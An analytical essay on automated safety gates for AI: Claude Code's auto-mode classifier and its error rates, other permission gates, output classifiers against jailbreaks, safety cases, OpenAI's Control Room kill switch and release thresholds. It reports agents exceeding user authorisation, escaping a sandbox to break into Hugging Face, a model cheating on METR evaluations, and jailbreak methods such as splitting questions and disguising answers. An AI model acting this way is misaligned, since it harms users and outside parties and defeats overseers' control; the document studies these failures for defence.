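The airline's rules suit fixed gates because its database records the relevant facts. Rules for coding agents are often harder to enforce this way. Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. They can also set permission rules that block particular commands, files or web domains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the written security rules the built-in controls could enforce.

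An automated classifier labeled 16.6% of the written rules as enforceable, but comparison with human labels suggested that this figure was much too high. The classifier tended to count a written rule as enforceable whenever it mentioned a command or file that a permission rule could block, even if the permission rule could not express the whole condition. For example, the controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because they do not inspect file contents. A custom program could search for text that looks like a password, but it would miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. A team that wants to enforce most of its written rules therefore needs either better programs or a gate that can interpret the rules.

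### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model as the gate. Anthropic designed it to replace the approval prompts that users had mostly stopped reading. A tool call goes through up to five steps:

1. *Allowlist.* Auto mode immediately allows tools that only read or search, along with narrow commands that the user has approved in advance. It sets aside any broad approval that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
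2. *Edits inside the project.* It also allows these without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. *Fast filter.* Every other call goes to a classifier, a language model that first answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. *Reasoning.* If the filter flags the call, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. The call runs if this second verdict clears it.
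5. *Retry.* If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier, and the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This also removes some relevant facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a list or invented its name.

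### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. The second contained 52 real *overeager* actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
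|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming that the errors are independent and that the calls are like those in Anthropic's sample. With the fast filter alone, a false block would be almost certain. Anthropic believes that most of the false blocks that still occur at the 0.4% rate only require a retry.

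The miss rate is much less certain, because about 9 misses in 52 cases give a Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

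The interval for the synthetic attempts is narrower, about 4% to 7%, because the sample is larger. But it applies only to generated attempts at one kind of harm, so a team should not use 5.7% as the miss rate for deleted branches.

These figures don't show what share of blocks are correct, because Anthropic does not report how common harmful calls are. If 1 call in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 83% of those, about 17% of its blocks would be correct. That share depends mostly on the assumed rate of harmful calls. If the rate were 1 in 100 instead, 68% of blocks would be correct, whereas keeping it at 1 in 1,000 and varying the miss rate from 9% to 30% gives a share between 15% and 18%.

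Even a precision of 17% could justify blocking, because under the expected-loss rule a block is then worthwhile if the harm it averts is more than about five times as bad as a false block. Deleting colleagues' work is far more than five times as bad as making an agent try again.

Retrying also gives an overeager agent more chances to get a harmful action through. If each variation on the action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, but auto mode still needs a limit on denials because of this risk.

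Reports from customers are weaker evidence than they seem. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, says that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. However, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls each would include a denial even if every denial were a mistake. Someone would have to read the denials to find out how many were right.

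### Why consent is hard to judge

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request such as "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

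Consent is a judgment criterion because even when it is clear what the user wrote, whether those words cover a particular action is open to interpretation. The answer may depend on what the user knew, how much damage the action could do, and what people on that team normally mean by "clean up". Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

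Ignoring consent does not work either. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls and not the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Deleting a branch, for example, can be right or a serious mistake, depending on the request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether safety classifiers can make this distinction. It presents each of 50 scenarios with four different authorisation contexts, so a classifier that relies only on the operation cannot get them all right.

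The source of an instruction matters as well as its wording. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and four other defences on tool calls that a task did not need, such as paying the wrong amount of rent. Instructions in the agent's system prompt, the text that sets up the agent before the user writes anything, made it propose each call. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

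That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction, but it is a weakness if other text can be treated as the user's. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the first one's instructions as though they came from a user, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore has the classifier check the instructions when the first agent hands over the work, because at that point it can still compare them with the real user's request.

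Some actions are dangerous enough to block regardless of what the user has said. Auto mode now has *hard denies* for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier should never approve these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier must still recognise the action, but it no longer has to decide whether the user consented to it. This prevents misses caused by misreading consent, but it also blocks some actions that users wanted.

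### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for the kinds of task that cause trouble, such as clearing up old branches, cancelling jobs or restarting services. Each request specified which items the agent could change, but often vaguely, and similar items belonging to other people were nearby. The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something.

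| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Version control makes such edits easy to reverse when the files contain ordinary code, but it offers less protection when the files record the state of a running system, as some did in this test. Anthropic's choice is understandable, because having the classifier review these edits would cost more and produce more false blocks. However, a miss rate for the classifier alone does not count actions that the classifier never reviews.

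In the branch tasks, which are closest to the old-branches example, auto mode blocked 5 of 22 unsafe actions. Across all tasks, the agent completed 32.8% safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate. Most of the improvement came from the service-restart tasks, where auto mode blocked some unauthorised restarts but also 13 legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. A language model also labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels. The rates are for requests near the limit of what a user has allowed, where auto mode seems weakest.

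The classifier may also have lacked information it needed. Whether a job belonged to the user was a matter of fact in this test, but a classifier that receives no tool results may be unable to determine it. Anthropic has since given its classifier more facts, including whether a project has unsaved work before the agent discards changes and whether the destination of an upload is public. More facts could correct some mistakes about permission, since not all of them are mistakes of interpretation.

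### Auto mode compared with people

A gate with these error rates might still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research firm. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

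The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The published totals are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them approve whatever passed the classifier would have added little. Their attention also declined during a session, with refusals of dangerous commands falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

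This is strong evidence that people who have to approve every command stop reading them, but weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have trusted the study to be harmless. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and auto mode's known weakness is with commands that are clearly dangerous but not clearly authorised. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. It also does not report how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test.

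According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans presented for approval. A plan may contain more to disagree with. People may also make better judgments when they see the whole task and have fewer decisions to make. If so, a company could ask users to approve plans and leave individual commands to the classifier.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode, and their choice may depend on the risk. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even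 if manual approval is safer.

Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research attacked its classifier with synthetic harmful actions, shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, and tested it again after Anthropic had made changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through text they read, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, though, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

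Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data. Most users will therefore have this gate without having chosen it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

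### Separating danger from permission

Auto mode's classifier often detects the danger but misjudges whether the action is permitted. One response is to judge the two separately, as Hu and colleagues do in Jev-Guard. Its gate returns "allow", "ask" or "block" based on the user's goal, the proposed call and the operator's limits, without using the diagnosis of harm. If the score for "allow" is below 0.55, the gate returns "ask".

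Hu and colleagues compared this gate with a larger language model that did the same job. Jev-Guard took 1.33 seconds to review each ordinary task, while the larger model took 4.80 seconds. But Jev-Guard refused 25 actions and the larger model refused 3. Agents completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks under Jev-Guard and 57 under the larger model, a difference that could be due to chance.

No violations were detected with either gate or without one, so the experiment can't show that either gate prevents harm. The gate does not use the diagnosis, so Jev-Guard's 93.7% accuracy in diagnosing unsafe material does not improve the gate's decisions, and an operator who tightens a diagnostic rule will not change what the gate blocks. Separating the diagnosis from the decision to block allows legitimate work on harmful material, but deciding which actions to permit is as hard as before.

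### Letting the agent resubmit

The Decision Gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check facts and a model to answer questions about the conversation. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the written policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records for violations, and a second model answers the questions, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. Its answer counts as "no" only if it gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

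If either part finds a violation, the agent can correct the call, ask the customer, or resubmit the same call if it thinks the call was right. After two such rounds, the next proposed call runs without a check. This prevents a false alarm from stopping a task permanently, but it also lets a persistent agent get past a correct alarm, so for such an agent the check is closer to a warning than a block.

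On the airline benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the code did most of the work:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

These results come from a single attempt at each of 50 tasks, so small differences mean little. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once helped as much as the full gate did. That agent seems to have benefited from reconsidering its changes, whether or not the gate's verdict was right.

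At first the code raised false alarms on 11.3% of correct changes, for instance because it treated an error message as a customer's record. A language model then repaired the code using examples of these false alarms, and the rate fell to 1.4% on tasks held back for testing.

*Think Before You Act* also reports a test of the questions alone on 260 changes that people or records had shown to be right or wrong.

 

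The questions caught 32 of the 101 wrong changes and raised false alarms on 2 of the 159 right ones. Of the wrong changes, 42 violated nothing the questions covered, because the questions were about the airline's policy and not the customer's request. For example, a cancellation could follow the policy but be for the wrong booking.

### Which conditions each gate meets

| Gate | Facts settle the criterion | Cheap to run and confirm | Low measured error rates |
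|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cancellation rule | Yes | Yes | No known false blocks, but tested on the tasks it was written for |
| Airline baggage rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auto mode | Not when consent is in doubt | Cheap to run, but often only the user can confirm a block | False blocks low in ordinary work, misses not |
| Jev-Guard's gate | Only for the operator's explicit limits | Quick to run, but it gives no reasons | Not established |
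| Decision Gate | For the code, not the questions | Yes, since it names the violation | Few false alarms, many misses |

The cancellation rule comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and a company could reasonably let it block actions after testing it on new tasks. The baggage rule should only advise until someone fixes it. People need to judge a sample of the refusals from Jev-Guard's gate before anyone can say whether it should block actions.

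Auto mode fails the first condition, and its miss rate is too high to satisfy the third, but there is still a good case for letting it block actions. A false block usually requires only a retry, while a miss can destroy work, and many users would otherwise approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off. So a criterion that needs judgment does not rule out blocking when a false block does little harm and is easy to recover from. The misses are a reason not to rely on auto mode alone, but making it advisory would not reduce them.

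Consent differs from most criteria that require judgment because somebody knows the answer. A user who asked an agent to clean up old branches can say in a few seconds which ones they meant. The system can therefore confirm a block over consent quickly if the user is present, but it has no proper way to confirm one while they are asleep.

Companies can therefore combine the two kinds of gate. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings and let auto mode judge the rest. In the case of the old branches, the fixed rule against deleting commits found nowhere else could hold the deletion, and auto mode could judge the agent's other commands. If the agent runs overnight, it can carry on with other work and leave the deletion for the user to approve in the morning.

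## Blocking model outputs, training runs and releases

AI companies also use safety checks that can block a single answer, a training run or the release of a model. A company's models produce millions of answers a day, so software has to judge them. The company may release only a few models a year, so people have time to decide on each one.

### Stopping an answer

A model's answer could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies train their models to refuse requests for such help, but people find prompts, known as *jailbreaks*, that get round the training. Some companies therefore add an output classifier, a second model that reads the answer as the first model writes it and stops the answer if it becomes dangerous.

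*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, in which one classifier checked the question and another checked the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both. Some split a question across several functions in a piece of code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The disguised answer looked harmless to the second classifier, which had not read the question.

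Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. In the final system the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already computed while writing. The probe costs almost nothing to run. It examines every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the second classifier. The system then combines the two scores,

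$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and stops the answer if the result is too high.

Anthropic offered people rewards for breaking each version. They tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a jailbreak counted as serious if the model answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

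| | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. The 2025 paper reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If that figure is a fair baseline, the final system adds less than 1%.

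The figure for false blocks is also reliable. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in shadow mode, on a month of real traffic. It includes any genuine attempts at misuse, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. The improvement over the first system is less certain. The 2025 paper reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, but that was only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it flagged 0.073%.

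The evidence on misses is weaker. The final system's lower rate of serious jailbreaks could be luck. If it were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can also reuse it, so one success in 198,000 attempts does not mean that the system misses one harmful request in 198,000. That jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the reward programme found one that worked on all eight questions, but expert attackers outside it did find such jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

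An attacker who succeeds may still get a poorer answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Output classifiers fail the first condition because deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes judgment. They take little compute to run, but their blocks are hard to confirm, because a reviewer needs to understand the science and the company can't show the withheld text to the person who asked for it. The case for letting them block depends on the stakes. Suppose a classifier stops 5,000 of the ten million requests a company receives each day, and 100 of those 5,000 are dangerous. Only 2% of the blocks are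 correct, but the expected-loss rule still justifies blocking if a dangerous answer does, on average, more than 49 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That average could still be high because a single attack could kill thousands, even though most people who ask a dangerous question will never build anything.

### Researchers who are refused

Most people would barely notice one refusal in 2,000 requests. Biologists and security researchers are likely to get far more refusals, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. The average rate can be low even when theirs is high, as it was for the security testers in the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did, but they give no separate rate for scientists.

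One remedy is an override for approved people, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that researchers said they had lost access through the programme. The report is a brief summary on an aggregator site and doesn't give the number of researchers affected or the reason. Such an override is easy to withdraw, and a company is most likely to withdraw it when it is worried about its models, which may also be when defenders most need to use them.

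Another remedy is to pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged request is harmful, $B$ the cost to a harmless user of a refusal, $b$ the smaller cost of a weaker answer, and $\ell$ the harm that the weaker model's answer would do in the wrong hands. Passing the request on is better than refusing when

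$$(1-p)(B-b) > p\,\ell$$

With $p = 0.02$, $B = 50$ and $b = 10$, this holds only if $\ell$ is below 1,960. If an answer from the stronger model would do harm of a million, the weaker model's answer can do no more than about 0.2% of that harm. The fallback model must therefore be nearly useless for causing that particular harm or have its own safeguards, since a generally weaker model may still know a good deal of chemistry.

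The company should also tell the user about the switch. A biologist who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may rely on a mistake in it. Telling users also helps the company learn about false blocks, since people can't complain about one they never noticed.

### A safety case before a training run

A model can cause harm before it has any users. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

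At the end of September OpenAI published guidelines that call for a *safety case* before a company trains its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as deployment.

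OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached this standard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

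In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the software that runs the model, and that software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, every later request fails, so the job's own program may keep running but gets no more output from the model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case.

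Raj doesn't say whether Control Room itself rejects a job with no case, but software could easily do so. It could also check more than whether a case exists:

| Software can settle | People have to judge |
|---|---|
| A safety case is on file for this job | Whether its argument is sound |
| Every required reviewer has approved it, and the approval is still in date | Whether the reviewers understood it |
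| The job uses only the model, tools and network connections that the case lists | Whether those limits make the run safe enough |

A program can decide the last item on the left only if the case lists its limits in a form the program can read. The facts about the job must also come from the servers running it, not from the researcher.

Unlike the proofs in proof-carrying code, a safety case takes experts days to assess, and they may still get it wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet, except for connections to some services used for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. A safety case written before that search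 could have listed every connection accurately and still been wrong about how safe they were. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training in October with no internet access.

Giving several people a veto helps only if they notice different problems. If three managers each independently spot half of the unsound cases, together they stop 87.5%. But they read the same document, work for the same company and may each assume the others have read it more carefully. A team in a hurry could also copy last month's case and change the dates, and the software would accept it.

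So software should block a job that has no valid case, but a valid case shouldn't count as evidence that the job is safe. This narrower gate meets the first two conditions, since a researcher can confirm in a minute that an approval has expired. Most false blocks would come from clerical mistakes, which are also quick to correct.

### Stopping a run that has started

A safety case can't cover everything, so OpenAI also monitors its training runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this increases the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes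 that the alert is false.

This rule is useful because anyone can check whether 30 minutes have passed, even when it takes hours to settle whether the alert is right. A program could enforce the deadline, and the September guidelines similarly recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

The September incident is a good argument for automation. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room would speed up the last step by cutting off a job within 35 seconds of receiving the order, but it would not shorten the time people spend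 deciding whether to give that order.

OpenAI put Control Room in the software that runs its models because researchers write the code for each job themselves and change it often. There, neither a broken job nor an agent that edits the job's code can disable the control that can stop it. The risk from agents is real, because OpenAI's agents have weakened safeguards they could reach. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, research jobs get no output from any model. This is reasonable because research can usually wait.

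CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs this way or how many of the alerts behind those stops were false. The company did replay the records of the July incident through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is a single case that OpenAI had studied while improving the monitors, and the next escape may look different.

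Even so, an automatic stop seems justified here. A false stop wastes some computing time and annoys a research team, but the team can usually resume the run later, whereas failing to stop a dangerous run could mean another break-in at an outside company.

### Could a score stop a release?

OpenAI once had something close to an automatic rule for releases. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of risk. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The company's leaders still made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

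OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model may be released if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Deciding whether a route to harm is "unprecedented" or a risk is "sufficiently" minimized takes judgment. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain more about how the threshold works.

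A numerical limit would avoid such arguments, provided that the number meant something. One candidate is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

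| Attempts in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a company blocked any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. The rule would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method and block it under the other two. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

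The company could settle the scoring in advance by adopting METR's usual method. But a model could then lower its score by cheating more, which would make it more likely to pass a gate that blocks high scores, even though cheating is a reason to worry about it. The scoring rule would be exact but the measure would still be unsound, as with the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The company could instead block any model whose score is too uncertain, as Jeon's repaired gate blocks a release when some of its tests have not run. That rule would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR's overall judgment was right, this would have been a false block, at least for self-improvement.

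OpenAI has since suggested a different measure. In a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes, it would base limits on capability partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

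A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower values are better. Perplexity takes few resources to calculate, and there is no task on which the model could cheat. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A model that predicts text well would not necessarily do harm, so a company would still have to judge its safeguards. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations.

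Passing a fixed set of tests does not guarantee that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored access.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

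A capability limit would have been unsuitable here because the concern was what the model did without permission. Claude Code's auto mode also makes many of its mistakes when deciding whether an action was authorised. A company could set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a fixed test, but someone would have to label the actions, and the acceptable rate would depend on their severity, since reading a file without permission is less serious than attacking another company's server.

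The decision shows that people at an AI company will sometimes stop a planned release. Outsiders rarely learn of those discussions, so they can infer little from it about how often people allow a release they should have stopped.

### Who should be able to waive the limit?

The main argument for an automatic stop is that the people who decide are under commercial pressure. A late model loses customers to rivals, and they can nearly always find a reason to discount a worrying result. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework in 2025, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wondered in Fortune (2025) whether the company was just chasing revenue. Another researcher told the magazine that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing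 a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

None of this proves that anyone waived a limit for money. To make their case, supporters of an automatic stop would need examples of models that were released despite crossing a limit written in advance, without good safety reasons for the exception. They would also need to show that the people under pressure couldn't change the limit. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, when its models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the document dates from 2023, so there may be good reasons to rewrite it, but a rule hardly constrains a company that can change it at that point.

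The main argument against a binding limit is that it would still bind if the measure behind it were flawed. It could hold back a useful model for months, or let a dangerous one through because everyone treated the score as the decision. Measuring the limit's error rate would take years. Even if a company applied it to 20 harmless models and never stopped one, the true rate of false stops could still be as high as 14%. Very few models are known to have been too dangerous to release, so nobody can say how many the limit would miss.

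Those who prefer to leave the decision to people should also be able to point to a written limit, the evidence the decision-makers saw, and the reasons for each exception. Someone independent should be able to publish a disagreement. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of this standard, as METR itself says, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. However, METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

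A score could still start an automatic hold that named people can lift. Software would block the release of a model that was over the limit, or whose score was too uncertain, until those people had recorded why it was safe enough. This rule would have held GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's reasoning about the other evidence could have supported its release a few days later. The hold should be harder to lift if the company plans to publish the model for anyone to download, because it can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

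## Conditions written into law and engineering requirements

AI companies are still working out when software should be able to block a model's actions. Courts, aircraft designers and car regulators have dealt with automatic intervention for longer, and some have written requirements for it. Those requirements are a useful test of the three conditions because the people who wrote them did not have those conditions in mind.

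### A defamatory comment and its copies

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens and refugees, with a comment insulting the party's parliamentary chair, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, whose photograph appeared in the post. Facebook did not delete the comment when she asked. In December a Vienna court ordered the company to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the same allegations, in the same words or words with an equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post in Austria, but the dispute over other users' copies reached Austria's supreme court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

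EU law forbids member states to make a platform monitor everything its users post, yet nobody can find copies of a comment without searching through posts. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a search for something specific is not general monitoring. A national court may therefore order a platform to remove every post whose content is identical to something the court has found illegal, whoever posted it. The order can also cover equivalent content, within limits:

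- The message must be essentially unchanged.
- The order must specify what to look for, such as the name of the person and the content that the court found illegal.
- The differences in wording must not require the platform to make an "independent assessment" of the post.

The Court included equivalent content because a defamatory comment is illegal for its message, not its exact words. If an order covered only exact copies, anyone could evade it by changing a word, and the victim would have to sue again each time.

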